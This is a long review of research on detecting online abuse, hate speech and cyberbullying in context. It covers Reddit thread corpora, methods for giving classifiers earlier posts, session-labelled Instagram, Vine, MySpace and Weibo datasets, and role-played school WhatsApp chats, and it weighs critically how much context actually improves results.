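Current language models can process a parent post easily, but it doesn't affect their judgments as it affects people's. On the posts from this dataset, Yue and Vance compared replies to toxic comments with replies to civil ones. Human raters were 2.5 times as likely to call the first group toxic when they saw only the reply, and 3.4 times as likely when they also saw the parent. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, the ratio fell from 1.46 without the parent to 1.24 with it, and it also fell for two open models. Showing a model the conversation is therefore not yet a substitute for labels from people who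 have read it.

Such labels remain uncommon. Most systems still classify isolated comments, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026). Some newer corpora show annotators the thread from the start. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages label just under 3,000 Reddit comments within their threads. But these annotators did not label the comments alone as well, so the corpus doesn't show how many labels the thread changed.

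## Reddit threads and reply pairs: what classifiers gain from earlier posts

A classifier can learn to use earlier posts only from data whose labels depend on them. Two Reddit corpora from 2021 and 2022 provide such labels. Since 2021, researchers have tried several ways of giving classifiers the earlier posts, with gains ranging from zero to several points of F1. Some of the larger gains come mostly from sources other than the conversation.

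### The Contextual Abuse Dataset

*Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) presents a corpus of Reddit threads. Annotators worked through each thread in full and labelled every entry knowing what came before it. The researchers started with 117 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that were likely to contain abuse, and kept 16 after dropping those that had a clear political ideology, attacked only one group or were no longer active. They chose communities instead of searching for abusive words because keyword searches bias a sample towards certain topics and authors. The corpus contains 26,550 titles, post texts and comments from 1,394 threads, dating from February to July 2019.

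Twelve annotators trained for four weeks. Two of them labelled each entry independently, and the annotators then discussed every disagreement with an expert. They could give an entry more than one label, and for most categories they recorded whether they had needed earlier content to choose the label.

| Category | What it covers | Labels | Needed earlier content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-directed abuse | Attacks on a group such as a religion, race or gender | 2,712 | 24.6% |
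| Affiliation-directed abuse | Attacks on a group people choose to join, such as a party or profession | 1,366 | 24.4% |
| Person-directed abuse | Attacks on someone in the thread or another identifiable person | 1,112 | 31.2% |
| Counter-speech | Challenges to another user's abuse | 220 | 100% |
| Non-hateful slurs | Slurs used without contempt, for example reclaimed ones | 149 | 0% |
| Neutral | Everything else | 21,935 | Not recorded |

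Across the three kinds of abuse, annotators needed earlier content for 1,346 of 5,190 labels (26%). Often they needed it to work out who "they" referred to, or to see that the entry endorsed someone else's abuse. For example, "Go do it!" seems harmless unless the reader knows that the previous user wanted to shoot members of some group. The annotation rules set the rate at 100% for counter-speech and 0% for slurs, so those two figures are not findings.

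The 26% is based on annotators' own reports of needing context. Nobody labelled the entries without the thread, so the figure can't be compared with the shares of labels that changed on Wikipedia and Twitter. The lack of a context flag on neutral entries is a bigger limitation. On Twitter, most labels that changed when annotators saw the conversation went from abusive to not abusive, and CAD doesn't record how often that happened on Reddit.

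Vidgen and colleagues trained BERT on the entries without their threads. The model detected 60.1% of the identity-directed abuse that annotators could recognise from the entry alone, but only 25.3% of the abuse that needed the thread. If adding the thread let the model detect both groups at the higher rate, recall for the whole category would rise from 51% to about 60%. Context could therefore add at most about nine points to recall in this category, unless it also helped the model detect abuse that is clear from the entry alone. Yue and Vance used the corpus as a test set in 2026.

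### Hate speech or an answer to it

CAD has too little counter-speech to train a classifier on, and its annotators had low agreement on that label (a kappa of 0.27, against 0.58 overall). Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, collected much more counter-speech. They searched Reddit for comments containing any of a long list of hate words, then paired each comment with the one it answered and with each of its replies, giving 6,846 parent-reply pairs.

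One group of crowd-workers labelled Reddit replies as hate, counter-hate or neutral after reading the parent comment, and another group labelled the same replies without it. "You're a sick person" looked like hate by itself, but workers who saw that it answered a comment telling someone to go and watch incest porn labelled it counter-hate. "A brick is more effective" looked neutral until workers saw that the parent comment proposed hitting a woman in the face with a chair.

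| Label with the parent in view | Share of replies | Hate when read alone | Counter-hate when read alone | Neutral when read alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 28% | 57.4% | 8.4% | 34.2% |
| Counter-hate | 23% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 55.1% |
| Neutral | 49% | 9.7% | 8.1% | 82.2% |

By these figures, about 38% of labels changed, although Yu and colleagues write that judgments change for most comments. Counter-hate is the only category in which most labels changed, partly because it is defined as opposing hate in another comment. Some of the 38% must be noise, because different people labeled the comments in the two conditions.

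A message-level classifier that perfectly reproduced the context-free labels would flag about a quarter of the replies as hate. Of those flags, 64% would be right, 19% would fall on neutral replies, and 17% would fall on replies opposing someone else's hate.

Swearing in a reply suggested that the reply was hateful, while swearing in the parent comment suggested that the reply was counter-hate. A model that only measures the amount of swearing in the exchange would therefore tend to flag the wrong person. Yu and colleagues found that neural networks classified replies significantly better when they were also given the parent comment.

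### Four ways to give a classifier context

The simplest method is to join the parent and the reply into one text, with a marker between them, and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. BERT turns this text into a vector of 768 numbers, from which a final layer calculates the probability of abuse. BERT processes each token using all the others, so it can connect the "it" in "Go do it!" to "shoot" in the parent. But BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so longer texts have to be cut. Also, because one vector represents both texts, abuse in the parent can make a harmless reply look abusive.

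The second method encodes the texts separately. BERT processes the parent and the reply in different passes and produces a vector for each, and the final layer takes the two vectors side by side as input. If there are several earlier posts, the program can add their vectors or pass them in order through a recurrent network, which updates a running summary after each post. This keeps the reply distinct, but BERT compresses the parent without access to the reply, so it may discard the detail that the reply refers to. Adding the vectors also loses the order of the posts.

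A graph keeps track of who replied to whom. Nouri, Cointet and Clavel used one in *Graphically Speaking*, with each comment as a node and each reply as a link. BERT first gives every comment a vector. The network then updates each vector by mixing in those of the linked comments:

x_m(new) = ELU( Σ_n α_mn · W · x_n )

Here x_n is the vector of a comment linked to comment m, and W is a matrix learned in training. The weight α_mn, also learned, sets how much n contributes to m's updated vector. ELU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and compresses negative ones. Each round extends the reach by one link, so three rounds bring in comments up to three links away. After the last round, the program joins the updated vector to the comment's original one and uses both to classify the comment.

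Large threads don't fit in memory, so Nouri and colleagues kept roughly what a Reddit user sees by default: the original post, its five highest-scoring replies, the best reply to each of those, and the chain of replies leading to the comment being classified. They also linked the original post to every comment. Trimming can remove a relevant remark, and each round of mixing makes the vectors less distinct.

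The last method replaces the conversation with background written by a language model. Brook and Markov tested it in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash only the post, asked for neutral information about the people, events and implied meanings in it, and added the response to the classifier's input. The added text therefore supplies world knowledge, not conversational context. It can explain a coded term but can't reveal what "it" refers to in "Go do it!". Gemini may also get the background wrong.

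### Why joined text often fails

Anuchitanukul and colleagues compared the first two methods on six datasets in 2021. The models are old, but few later comparisons cover as many datasets. The scores below are F1 on the abusive class. "Two-part input" means joined text in a format that distinguishes the context from the comment for BERT. The last column gives the best score from three separate encodings.

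| Test data | Comment only | Joined text | Two-part input | Separate encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat lines written to fool a classifier | 0.661 | 0.614 | 0.623 | 0.662 |
| Conversations with chatbots | 0.748 | 0.737 | 0.747 | 0.765 |
| Menini's tweets | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.390 | 0.413 |
| Reddit threads found by hate keywords | 0.803 | 0.669 | 0.799 | 0.811 |
| Gab threads found by hate keywords | 0.906 | 0.842 | 0.907 | 0.911 |
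| CAD | 0.511 | 0.478 | 0.509 | 0.525 |

Joining the comment and its context into one text gave worse results than using the comment alone on all six. Anuchitanukul and colleagues attribute this to BERT's length limit, but that can't be the whole explanation. The chat lines and their context average about 42 words together, far below the limit. The joined text also ran from newest to oldest, so truncation would have removed the oldest posts first. Losing those posts should bring the score closer to that of the comment alone.

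More likely, the model could not distinguish the text it was classifying from the context. The two-part input contains the same words, but it recovered almost all of the loss on the Reddit threads. Nouri and colleagues later joined the texts and used Longformer, which accepts 4,096 tokens, but still gained nothing on CAD (F1 of 0.742, compared with 0.745 for BERT with the comment alone).

*Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, November 2026) tested newer models on replies joined to their parent posts. Coders read 7,388 English and Danish replies with the parent in view and judged whether each reply was hateful, whether it was constructive and whether it agreed with the parent. The best model's F1, averaged over the three tasks, was 82.0% with the parent and 81.6% without it. For hate, it was 86% either way.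 The parent and reply together averaged only 84 tokens, so length does not explain why the parent added so little.

Scores for the hateful class changed more than the averages did. When given the parent, the best model's F1 on hateful replies rose from 0.65 to 0.67, but another model's fell from 0.55 to 0.37.

The agreement task tests whether the models use the parent post, because whether a reply agrees depends on what it is replying to. The best model scored 0.71 on agreement without the parent and 0.72 with it. Words like "exactly" and "wrong" may be enough to classify most replies, but with so small a gain, the model is probably using the parent badly. The lack of a gain on hate is therefore only weak evidence that hate doesn't depend on the parent.

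### Gains on CAD from separate encoding and graphs

In the 2021 comparison, separate encoding scored 0.001 to 0.017 higher than the comment alone. Even these gains are slightly inflated, because they come from the best of three variants. Anuchitanukul and colleagues used a significance test that checks whether two models' scores are distributed differently, not whether one model is more accurate. They also report a 0.14 gain on the tweets, but their results table shows 0.01.

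Their most impressive result is on the CAD entries that needed the thread, where F1 rose from 0.562 to 0.681. Every entry in this subset is abusive, so false alarms are impossible and F1 depends only on recall. The comment-only BERT found 39% of the entries, and the contextual model found 52%. A model can improve on such a test just by flagging more comments. Microsoft's Azure moderation tool, which also read only the comment, scored 0.601, higher than the comment-only BERT, but it raised more false alarms on the full corpus. On the full corpus, where false alarms lower the score, the contextual model gained only 0.014.

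The graph model's gain is more likely to be real. Nouri and colleagues trained each model ten times on CAD and reported the average F1 with a 95% confidence interval. The graph model scored 0.762 ± 0.006, the comment-only model 0.745 ± 0.008, and the model with separate encoding 0.749. These scores are not comparable with the 2021 ones, because a similar comment-only model scored only 0.511 on the same corpus in 2021. The studies must have computed F1 or prepared the data differently.

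One user's whole post is "No u". Annotators called it abusive because it belongs to a chain of retorts that began with a homophobic insult three links earlier. Graph models missed it with one or two rounds of mixing but caught it with three or more. Over the whole test set, though, the number of rounds made little difference. One round scored 0.754, and the differences between two and five rounds were not statistically significant.

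### Finding the right earlier post

Gains may also be small because researchers give the model the wrong post. In *The Role of Context in Detecting the Target of Hate Speech*, Markov and Daelemans (2022) studied 3,346 hateful Dutch comments under news stories on Facebook. The classifier had to decide whether each comment attacked migrants or someone else. Annotators marked the comments that depended on context and identified the relevant text, which was the news post in 88% of these cases, the preceding comment in 7%, and a comment further up in 5%.

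This helps explain why adding the preceding comment left F1 at 0.63, while adding the news post raised it to 0.65. Adding only the text that the annotators had picked out raised it to 0.69. Markov and Daelemans conclude that context helps if the model can focus on the relevant part, and call the 0.69 score an upper bound because it relies on hand-picked context.

A problem with the 0.69 is that the mere presence of added text was a clue to the answer. Only comments marked as context-dependent had any text to add, and 60% of attacks on migrants were marked this way, against 31% of the others. A rule that labelled every comment with added text "migrants" and every comment without it "other" would score about 0.59 on the test set. Markov and Daelemans's model scored 0.60 when given only the added text.

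The changes in accuracy fit this explanation too.

| Comments in the test set | Correct, comment only | Correct, with picked context |
|---|---|---|
| Migrants, context added | 67% | 81% |
| Migrants, none added | 71% | 65% |
| Others, context added | 48% | 42% |
| Others, none added | 72% | 84% |

Accuracy rose in the two groups where the clue points to the right answer and fell in the two where it misleads. Accuracy on comments with no added text rose by 12 points in one of these groups, which the content of the context can't explain. The model may also have learned from the content, but this experiment can't separate the two effects.

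### Gains that do not come from the conversation

*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025), a study of 153,144 replies to tweets, reports the largest gains from contextual features. BERT's F1 rose from 0.70 with the reply's text to 0.82 with the best set of features, and logistic regression, a much simpler model, rose from 0.74 to 0.91.

Adding the parent tweet's text improved none of the four classifiers. BERT stayed at 0.70 and the other three got worse, one of them falling from 0.84 to 0.73. The gains came with further features such as word counts, sentence lengths and sentiment scores, many of them calculated from the reply itself. The most important ones included the reply's length and how negative its wording was, which a message-level classifier could also use.

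The 0.91 is also hard to believe. It comes from combining two groups of features that scored 0.34 and 0.53 separately, and adding a third group lowers the score to 0.56. Another classifier scored 0.52 on the same combination.

A more basic problem is that Alharthi and colleagues took their labels from Perspective, though a manual check found reasonable agreement. If Perspective scored each reply by itself, as it normally does, the label depended only on the reply's words. The parent post could then be at best a statistical clue to the label, and a reply that was abusive only in context would be labelled harmless. The study also found that features of the target's account, such as the number of followers, were nearly useless alone, with F1 between 0.17 and 0.34. However, these features describe the target's profile, not the relationship between sender and target.

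Brook and Markov got a smaller gain from generated background. They used 21,480 tweets from hate-group accounts, which other researchers had labelled without seeing a conversation. A classifier given only the post scored a macro F1 of 0.72. Joining the background to the post gave 0.73, and encoding the two separately gave 0.75. Two methods that blended them more deeply, one of which had Gemini rewrite the post, gave 0.71. Keeping the post distinct from its context helped, as it did with real conversations.

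Even the best version made new mistakes. It missed 158 hateful posts that the simpler model had caught. These were often short and blunt, such as "Fight me, communists", and a long neutral explanation made them look descriptive. It also wrongly flagged 187 harmless posts. One warned that becoming a "groyper", a member of a far-right movement, ruins people's lives, but the background explanation linked the post to the ideology it was warning against.

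### How labels and sampling affect the gain

| Study | Labels made with earlier posts in view | What the model received | F1 without | F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anuchitanukul and colleagues, CAD | Yes | Thread, encoded separately | 0.511 | 0.525 |
| *Graphically Speaking*, CAD | Yes | Trimmed thread as a graph | 0.745 | 0.762 |
| Dencker and colleagues, hate | Yes | Parent, joined | 0.86 | 0.86 |
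| Markov and Daelemans | Yes | Preceding comment, joined | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Alharthi and colleagues, BERT | No, by Perspective | Parent's text | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| *Leveraging LLMs*, tweets | No | Generated background | 0.72 | 0.75 |

In the studies where annotators labelled posts in context and classifiers were given the real earlier posts, the classifiers gained between zero and about two points. Labelling in context is necessary for a fair test, but it doesn't guarantee a gain.

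The way posts are sampled limits how much classifiers can gain from context. A keyword search finds posts whose own wording marks them as hateful. On the Gab threads, where 44% of posts were hateful, BERT reached 0.906 from the comment alone, so context could add little. Yu and colleagues also used keywords, but they included replies to the comments they found. Those replies don't have to contain a hate word, and their meaning often depends on the comment above. This is an easy way to collect context-sensitive posts, although the resulting sample is very different from ordinary Reddit.

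The usual explanation for small gains is that too few test posts depend on context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also gave this explanation for their null result on Wikipedia. On CAD it explains only part of the pattern. The graph model raised the share of correct predictions from 70.7% to 74.1% on comments that needed the thread, a gain of 3.4 points. It also gained 2.5 points on the other comments, though the confidence intervals there overlap. If the thread helped only by clarifying unclear comments, the gain on the other comments should be close to zero.

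The model may also be learning that abuse clusters, as it does on Wikipedia, and raising its score for any comment in a hostile thread. That would improve F1 on CAD, where far more people join in the abuse than object to it and only 220 labels are counter-speech. A moderation system that did this could wrongly flag people who object to abuse, because they post in the same hostile threads. Yu and colleagues' pairs would be a harder test of the graph model, since almost as many of the replies oppose hate as express it.

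## Instagram, Vine and MySpace: whole comment sections labelled for bullying

The Reddit corpora improved the labels on single posts. Other researchers have labelled whole sessions, giving one label to an opening post, such as a photograph, together with all its comments. In such a corpus, Maya's week in the class chat would be one example labelled "bullying" instead of eight labelled "harmless".

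Most work on session models uses two corpora that a team at the University of Colorado Boulder built in 2015. One comes from Instagram and the other from Vine, a defunct app for six-second looping videos.

### How researchers chose the sessions

Hosseinmardi, Mattson and colleagues (2015) describe the Instagram corpus in *Prediction of Cyberbullying Incidents on the Instagram Social Network*. They started from one random user and followed links between accounts until they had 25,000 public profiles and about 3.2 million sessions. They kept only sessions with at least 15 comments, because annotators can't judge repetition from two or three. To raise the share of bullying, they also required at least one swear word from someone other than the account's owner. They then drew 2,218 of the remaining sessions at random.

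Five crowd-workers judged each session. They saw the image next to a scrolling list of its comments and answered two yes-or-no questions, one about cyberaggression and one about cyberbullying. Under the instructions, bullying, unlike aggression in general, had to involve repetition and a power imbalance, such as a group attacking one person.

Rafiq, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2015), in *Careful what you share in six seconds*, used the same two questions and the same 15-comment minimum for Vine, but sampled differently. They sorted sessions into six bands by the share of comments containing a swear word, then took 170 sessions from each of the five lower bands and all 119 from the top one, where more than half of the comments contained swearing. Annotators watched the video and could see the commenters' usernames, which helped them tell whether the same people were commenting repeatedly.

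Bayzick, Kontostathis and Edwards built the older MySpace corpus in 2011 from discussion threads, which tend to drift away from their opening topic. As Yi and Zubiaga describe it, the researchers moved a window of ten posts along each thread, and three annotators decided whether each window contained cyberbullying. The guidelines listed nine kinds of cyberbullying, including flaming, a short, heated quarrel in which "there is no clear bully and victim" and little or no difference in power. Counting flaming as cyberbullying contradicts the usual definition of bullying. A ten-post window can also cut off earlier posts that would show that a quarrel is one-sided.

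| Corpus | Unit that annotators labelled | Items | Share labelled bullying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Image and its comments | 2,218 | 29% |
| Vine | Video and its comments | 969 | 31% |
| MySpace | Ten consecutive posts | 4,813 | 21% |

The Instagram and Vine percentages leave out sessions on which the annotators were too divided, and they are much higher than the platforms' base rates of bullying. On Vine, annotators found bullying in 5% of the sessions with the least swearing and 54% of those with the most, and most sessions on the platform had little swearing.

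### Aggression, bullying and swearing

The two questions were meant to separate bullying from ordinary aggression, but annotators mostly gave the same answer to both. On Instagram, they labelled 38% of sessions aggressive and 29% bullying, so roughly three-quarters of the aggressive sessions also counted as bullying. The number of votes a session received on one question correlated at 0.9 with the number it received on the other. Hosseinmardi and colleagues emphasise the sessions that were aggressive but not bullying.

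Some overlap is inevitable, because bullying is a kind of aggression. Perhaps most aggression in a long comment section is repeated and one-sided. Annotators may also have read many insults, labelled the session aggressive and then applied the extra conditions for bullying loosely. The labels don't show whether either explanation is right, because annotators weren't asked about repetition and power separately. The two answers differed more often on Vine, where 300 of the 969 sessions got more votes for aggression than for bullying. Another 45 got more votes for bullying, which the definitions rule out.

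The annotators did not treat all swearing as bullying. In *Detection of Cyberbullying Incidents on the Instagram Social Network*, Hosseinmardi, Mattson and colleagues (2015) labelled an earlier sample of 998 sessions in which more than 40% of other people's comments contained a negative word. A majority of annotators judged that nearly half of these sessions were not bullying. In the larger corpus, the share of sessions labelled as bullying rose until about 60% of comments were negative, then fell. The sessions with the most swearing were typically friendly banter or discussions of sport, politics or tattoos.

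In a further experiment, the Instagram team had workers label sessions that contained no swear words, and kept 1,142 of them. Adding these to the 1,954 sessions with reliable labels lowered the share of bullying from 29% to 18%. Those percentages correspond to about 567 bullying sessions before and 557 after, so the new sessions added almost none. Allowing for rounding, at most about 16 of the 1,142 (1.4%) can have been bullying.

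None of the eight messages to Maya contains a swear word. This kind of bullying may be rare under public Instagram photographs, but the crowd-workers probably overlooked some of it, because indirect bullying is easy for strangers to miss. Either way, the corpus contains hardly any examples of bullying in clean language for a classifier to learn from.

### Ten public datasets

Yi and Zubiaga reviewed ten publicly accessible cyberbullying datasets. By their count, six were collected by session, and four used a rigorous definition of cyberbullying that included repetition and a power imbalance. Only MySpace, Instagram and Vine met both criteria.

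Even a count of three may be too high, because the MySpace guidelines include a flaming category. The six session-based datasets include the Wikipedia comments, although Wulczyn and colleagues had workers judge each comment separately. Rosa, Pereira and colleagues (2019) had already reached a similar conclusion after analysing 22 studies of automatic detection. They found that cyberbullying was "often misrepresented in the literature", and that the resulting systems were inaccurate and would have little practical use.

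### From words to comments to a session

The best Instagram classifier of 2015, a simple model called a support vector machine, used the words and word pairs in a session's comments and had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.79. Because it pooled all the comments, it had no information about who wrote each one or in what order, so it can't have detected that one person kept posting abuse. Adding the number of followers, the number of likes and the content of the image made no real difference. On Vine, the best model was right 76% of the time. If the test data had the same share of bullying as the whole corpus, a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 69% of the time.

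Later models keep the comments apart and build up the session in two stages. In a hierarchical attention network, a recurrent network first reads the words of one comment and gives each word a vector. The model then calculates a weight for each word and adds up the weighted vectors:

c_i = Σ_t α_it · h_it

Here h_it is the vector of word t in comment i, α_it is its weight, and c_i is the vector for the whole comment. A second recurrent network reads the comment vectors in order and updates each one in the light of the others. The model weights and adds these in the same way:

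s = Σ_i β_i · g_i

Here g_i is the updated vector of comment i, β_i is its weight, and s represents the session. A final layer converts s into a probability of bullying. The weights, called attention, allow "nobody likes you" to affect the result much more than "great photo".

Attention is good at finding the worst comment, but it doesn't measure how many abusive comments there are. The weights in each sum add up to 1, so s is a weighted average. If one vicious comment gets nearly all the weight, s can be much the same as it would be after twenty such comments. The second recurrent network reads the comments in order, so it could in principle keep track of repetition, but the design doesn't force it to.

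Yi and Zubiaga describe another system that explicitly counts aggressive comments. It checks each comment for aggression and reports bullying once the aggression has been repeated often enough. The system counts only comments that look aggressive individually, so it would not count any from Maya's classmates.

Some models also use the time between comments. In the Instagram corpus, about 40% of comments in bullying sessions arrived within an hour of the previous one, compared with 30% in other sessions. Cheng and colleagues describe a model that learns to predict these gaps as well as the bullying label, so its session vector has to carry some information about timing. They also describe work by Soni and Singh, who treated each comment as a burst of activity that fades:

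a(t) = Σ_i e^(−λ(t − t_i))

The sum covers all comments posted up to time t, t_i is the time of comment i, and λ sets how quickly its effect fades. Suppose the effect halves every hour. Three comments within a minute then raise a(t) to almost 3, but three comments posted a day apart never raise it much above 1. The measure therefore rises sharply during a burst of comments but would barely register a campaign like Maya's, which has one or two messages a day.

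### Benchmark results and long sessions

Yi and Zubiaga compared published results for six session models. XBully did best on Instagram, and MMCD beat four of the others on Vine. Both models combine text with other information, such as images. Yi and Zubiaga then trained eight general-purpose language models on the Instagram and Vine corpora and measured their macro F1.

On Instagram, the session models XBully and MMCD beat all eight language models. On Vine, every language model except BERT and BERTweet (a version of BERT for tweets) beat both session models. Averaged over the two corpora, four language models (RoBERTa, MPNet, T5 and ELECTRA) beat both session models.

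I would not read much into the reversal on Vine. Yi and Zubiaga tested on 20% of the data, or about 194 Vine sessions, and about 60 of those were bullying. Catching six more or six fewer of them changes recall by ten percentage points.

Long sessions were a problem for all the language models of this generation. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, and the 998 Instagram sessions in the sample averaged 64 comments. The usual solution was to cut off whatever didn't fit. In *Learning like human annotators* (2023), Yi and Zubiaga instead slid a window along the session, used the model to classify each stretch of text, and combined its predictions into one label for the session. They argue that bullying can occur at any point in a session, so cutting the text may remove it. In tests with six language models and two session corpora, their method consistently outperformed three types of competing method.

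A sliding window works well if some stretch of the session looks like bullying when read alone. But if each window contains only one mild jibe, every window may look harmless, and combining the predictions has the same problem as adding up scores for Maya's messages.

Newer language models can read a long session at once. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* that this makes it possible to distinguish a single offensive remark from sustained bullying and to follow how people's roles change. They also warn that the models' answers vary with the prompt and the model version. A corpus with only one label per session makes it hard to check whether the models actually distinguish single remarks from sustained bullying.

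### SCCD: labels for sessions and comments

In *SCCD*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) labelled both whole sessions and individual comments. Their corpus contains 677 sessions and 38,999 comments from Weibo, a large Chinese social media platform. They found sessions by searching for words connected with gender, region, race and LGBTQ people, looking up well-known bullying incidents, and collecting discussions of popular daily events.

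The language model Doubao labelled most of the comments after receiving the session's opening post and some worked examples. It marked each comment as bullying or not and, for bullying comments, recorded whether the attack was explicit, whether it was sarcastic, and whether it targeted an individual or a group. People corrected its labels until 90% were right, and then it labelled the rest of the session by itself. The researchers later checked a tenth of the comments in every session and relabelled the 9% of sessions that fell short of 90% accuracy. Human annotators then read each post with its labelled comments and decided whether the session as a whole was bullying.

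When a dataset labels both whole sessions and individual comments, researchers can compare two groups of sessions with equal numbers of abusive comments, one group labelled bullying and the other not. A model that reacts only to rude words will score the groups alike, while one that has learned the pattern of bullying, such as one person returning to the same target, should score the first group higher. With session labels alone, researchers can't match the groups, because they don't know which comments were abusive.

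SCCD has few such pairs. Under its guidelines, annotators were to label a session as bullying only when the amount of bullying content reached a certain threshold, so the session label depends heavily on the number of abusive comments. Bullying sessions contain 26 abusive comments on average, and the others contain 1.3. Yang and colleagues tested models on comments and on sessions separately but did not run the matched comparison.

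| Model | Precision, comments | Recall, comments | Precision, sessions | Recall, sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's moderation tool | 62.3% | 21.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| COLDetector, trained on other offensive posts | 64.0% | 39.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| BERT | 70.2% | 62.5% | 89.5% | 84.7% |
| RoBERTa | 73.5% | 65.9% | 91.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | Not tested | 91.4% | 89.0% |

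The models' better results on sessions than on comments don't necessarily mean that they process sessions better. More than half of the sessions are bullying, compared with a quarter of the comments, and this higher share raises precision. Mistakes on individual comments also matter less when a session contains many comments. At its overall error rates, RoBERTa's comment classifier would flag about 21 comments in an average bullying session and four or five in an average harmless one. Counting the flags would separate most bullying sessions from harmless ones without the model having to recognise any pattern.

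To save money, the researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, only the opening post and the five comments with the most likes. It still detected 89.0% of the bullying sessions. With five random comments instead, it detected 78.6%. With no comments, it detected 64.5%, with a precision of 90.4%.

GPT-4o therefore identified nearly two-thirds of the bullying sessions without being given any replies, so it can't have relied on repetition among commenters. Some opening posts may have been abusive, but the topic was probably also a strong clue, since the researchers had collected many sessions by searching for sensitive subjects and known incidents. Yang and colleagues take the improvement from 64.5% to 89.0% as evidence that comments matter, which they clearly do. But five comments out of an average of 68 are rarely enough to show that anyone persisted, so they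 may mainly have confirmed that the discussion was hostile.

### Who bullied whom

When a session is labelled as bullying, a moderator still has to work out whom to stop and whom to protect. The one label covers the attackers, the target, anyone who defended the target and people who were only admiring the photograph. To separate these groups, researchers need labels for each participant's role.

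The label also doesn't show how many attackers there were. Twenty insults under a photograph may come from one person, or from twenty strangers who wrote one each. In the second case no attacker has repeated anything, but the target still reads twenty insults and is badly outnumbered. The Colorado team's definition allows for both cases because it accepts a group attacking one person as a power imbalance. However, suspending one account would end the first attack and do almost nothing about the second. The 15-comment minimum doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because it applies to the total number of comments regardless of how many people wrote them.

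The Instagram corpus appears to contain many crowds of strangers. Account owners in bullying sessions averaged about 463,000 followers. A few very large accounts can inflate an average, but the team had also noticed in its earlier sample that many of the accounts belonged to singers, other celebrities and tattoo artists, who attracted criticism from other users. In the later corpus, "he", "she" and "they" were over 30% more common in bullying sessions than in others, while "you" was about equally common. This would fit an audience talking about someone in the picture, but does not prove it.

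SCCD moves even further from the usual definition of bullying. About 40% of its bullying comments attack a group, such as people from Henan province, rather than an individual. One session rated highly severe begins with a post reporting an Indian party spokesman's remark that Indians distrust China because of the 1962 war. Hostile replies to such a post may well be hate speech, but it is hard to say who is being bullied.

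A single session can also be too small a unit to show harassment, because someone who leaves one snide remark under each of twelve photographs appears only once in each session. Hosseinmardi and colleagues suggested that future work use comments from an account's earlier sessions. This isn't possible with the Vine corpus, because each of its 969 sessions comes from a different account owner.

Some of the missing information is recoverable. SCCD records an anonymous identifier for each commenter, the time of each comment and the comment it replies to, so researchers could count how often the same person returns to the same target. Cheng and colleagues searched Instagram data for small patterns in who interacts with whom and in what order, and found a greater variety of these patterns in bullying sessions than in other sessions. They present this as an initial result, and it may partly reflect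 length, since bullying sessions on Instagram contain more words.

The harder problem is getting the right conversations. Emmery, Verhoeven and colleagues argue in *Current Limitations in Cyberbullying Detection* (2019) that, because access to good data is restricted, much of the field works with small, heterogeneous datasets and has not thoroughly evaluated whether its methods are applicable. Most cyberbullying takes place in private conversations, which researchers rarely see. Another ten thousand public comment sections would add more insults aimed at celebrities, but probably very few conversations like Maya's class chat.

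## Role-played school chats and their machine-written imitations

Class chats like Maya's are missing from public data partly because only a group's members can read its messages. The apps' privacy policies also prevent researchers from collecting the messages afterwards, as Ollagnier, Cabrio and colleagues (2022) note in *CyberAgressionAdo-v1*.

To use a real class chat, a researcher needs consent from the pupils and, because they are children, from their parents. If each family in a class of 25 independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be only about 7%. The bullies' families would have the most reason to refuse. Leaving out the messages of those who refused would create gaps like the ones in the Twitter threads, and classmates could probably recognise a published chat even without the names. Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) add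 in *Synthetic vs. Gold* that labelling such material exposes annotators to harmful content.

### Pupils acting out a scenario

Sprugnoli, Menini and colleagues avoided these problems in *Creating a WhatsApp Dataset to Study Pre-teen Cyberbullying* (2018) by collecting chats that were never private. Students aged 12 and 13 from three Italian school classes acted out bullying cases in WhatsApp groups. Each played one of four roles: victim, bully, supporter of the victim or supporter of the bully.

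The role-played chats used four scenarios. In one, a shy boy invites the class to his ballet show. In another, a pupil with good marks tells a teacher that classmates brought cigarettes to school, and those classmates face suspension. The third involves extra homework after parents intervene, and the fourth involves an awkward dancing video that spreads online.

The resulting ten conversations contain 2,192 messages and vary greatly in length. The four ballet chats have 1,077 messages in total, the two homework chats have 130 between them, and one conversation has fewer than ten. Annotators recorded the type of abuse, whether a message was sarcastic, and whether an apparent insult was really a joke.

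The types of abuse come from a scheme that Van Hee, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) applied to English and Dutch posts in *Automatic Detection of Cyberbullying in Social Media Text*. The scheme also records whether the post's author is a bully, a victim or a bystander. Its categories include threats, general insults, insults about someone's body or relatives, sexist and racist insults, defamation, sexual harassment and encouraging others to join in. One category covers both curses and exclusion, so "drop dead" and "you're not invited" can get the same label, which makes the scheme awkward for studying exclusion as a form of aggression.

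In earlier annotation work by Van Hee's team, human annotators agreed fairly well on whether a post was harmful, with a kappa of 0.69. Kappa was 0.66 for insults but 0 for defamation. *SynBullying* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2025) uses these figures as a benchmark for the WhatsApp chats, but the figures come from different posts.

Ollagnier and colleagues used a similar method with 142 pupils aged 16 to 18 in three French high schools. Groups of five to seven people chatted for 45 minutes under their characters' names. The scenarios, based on interviews and case studies from French schools, involved abuse about sexual orientation, weight, religion or ethnicity. The researchers added a fifth role, a conciliator who is friends with both sides. To protect the pupils, young researchers outside the room always played the victim.

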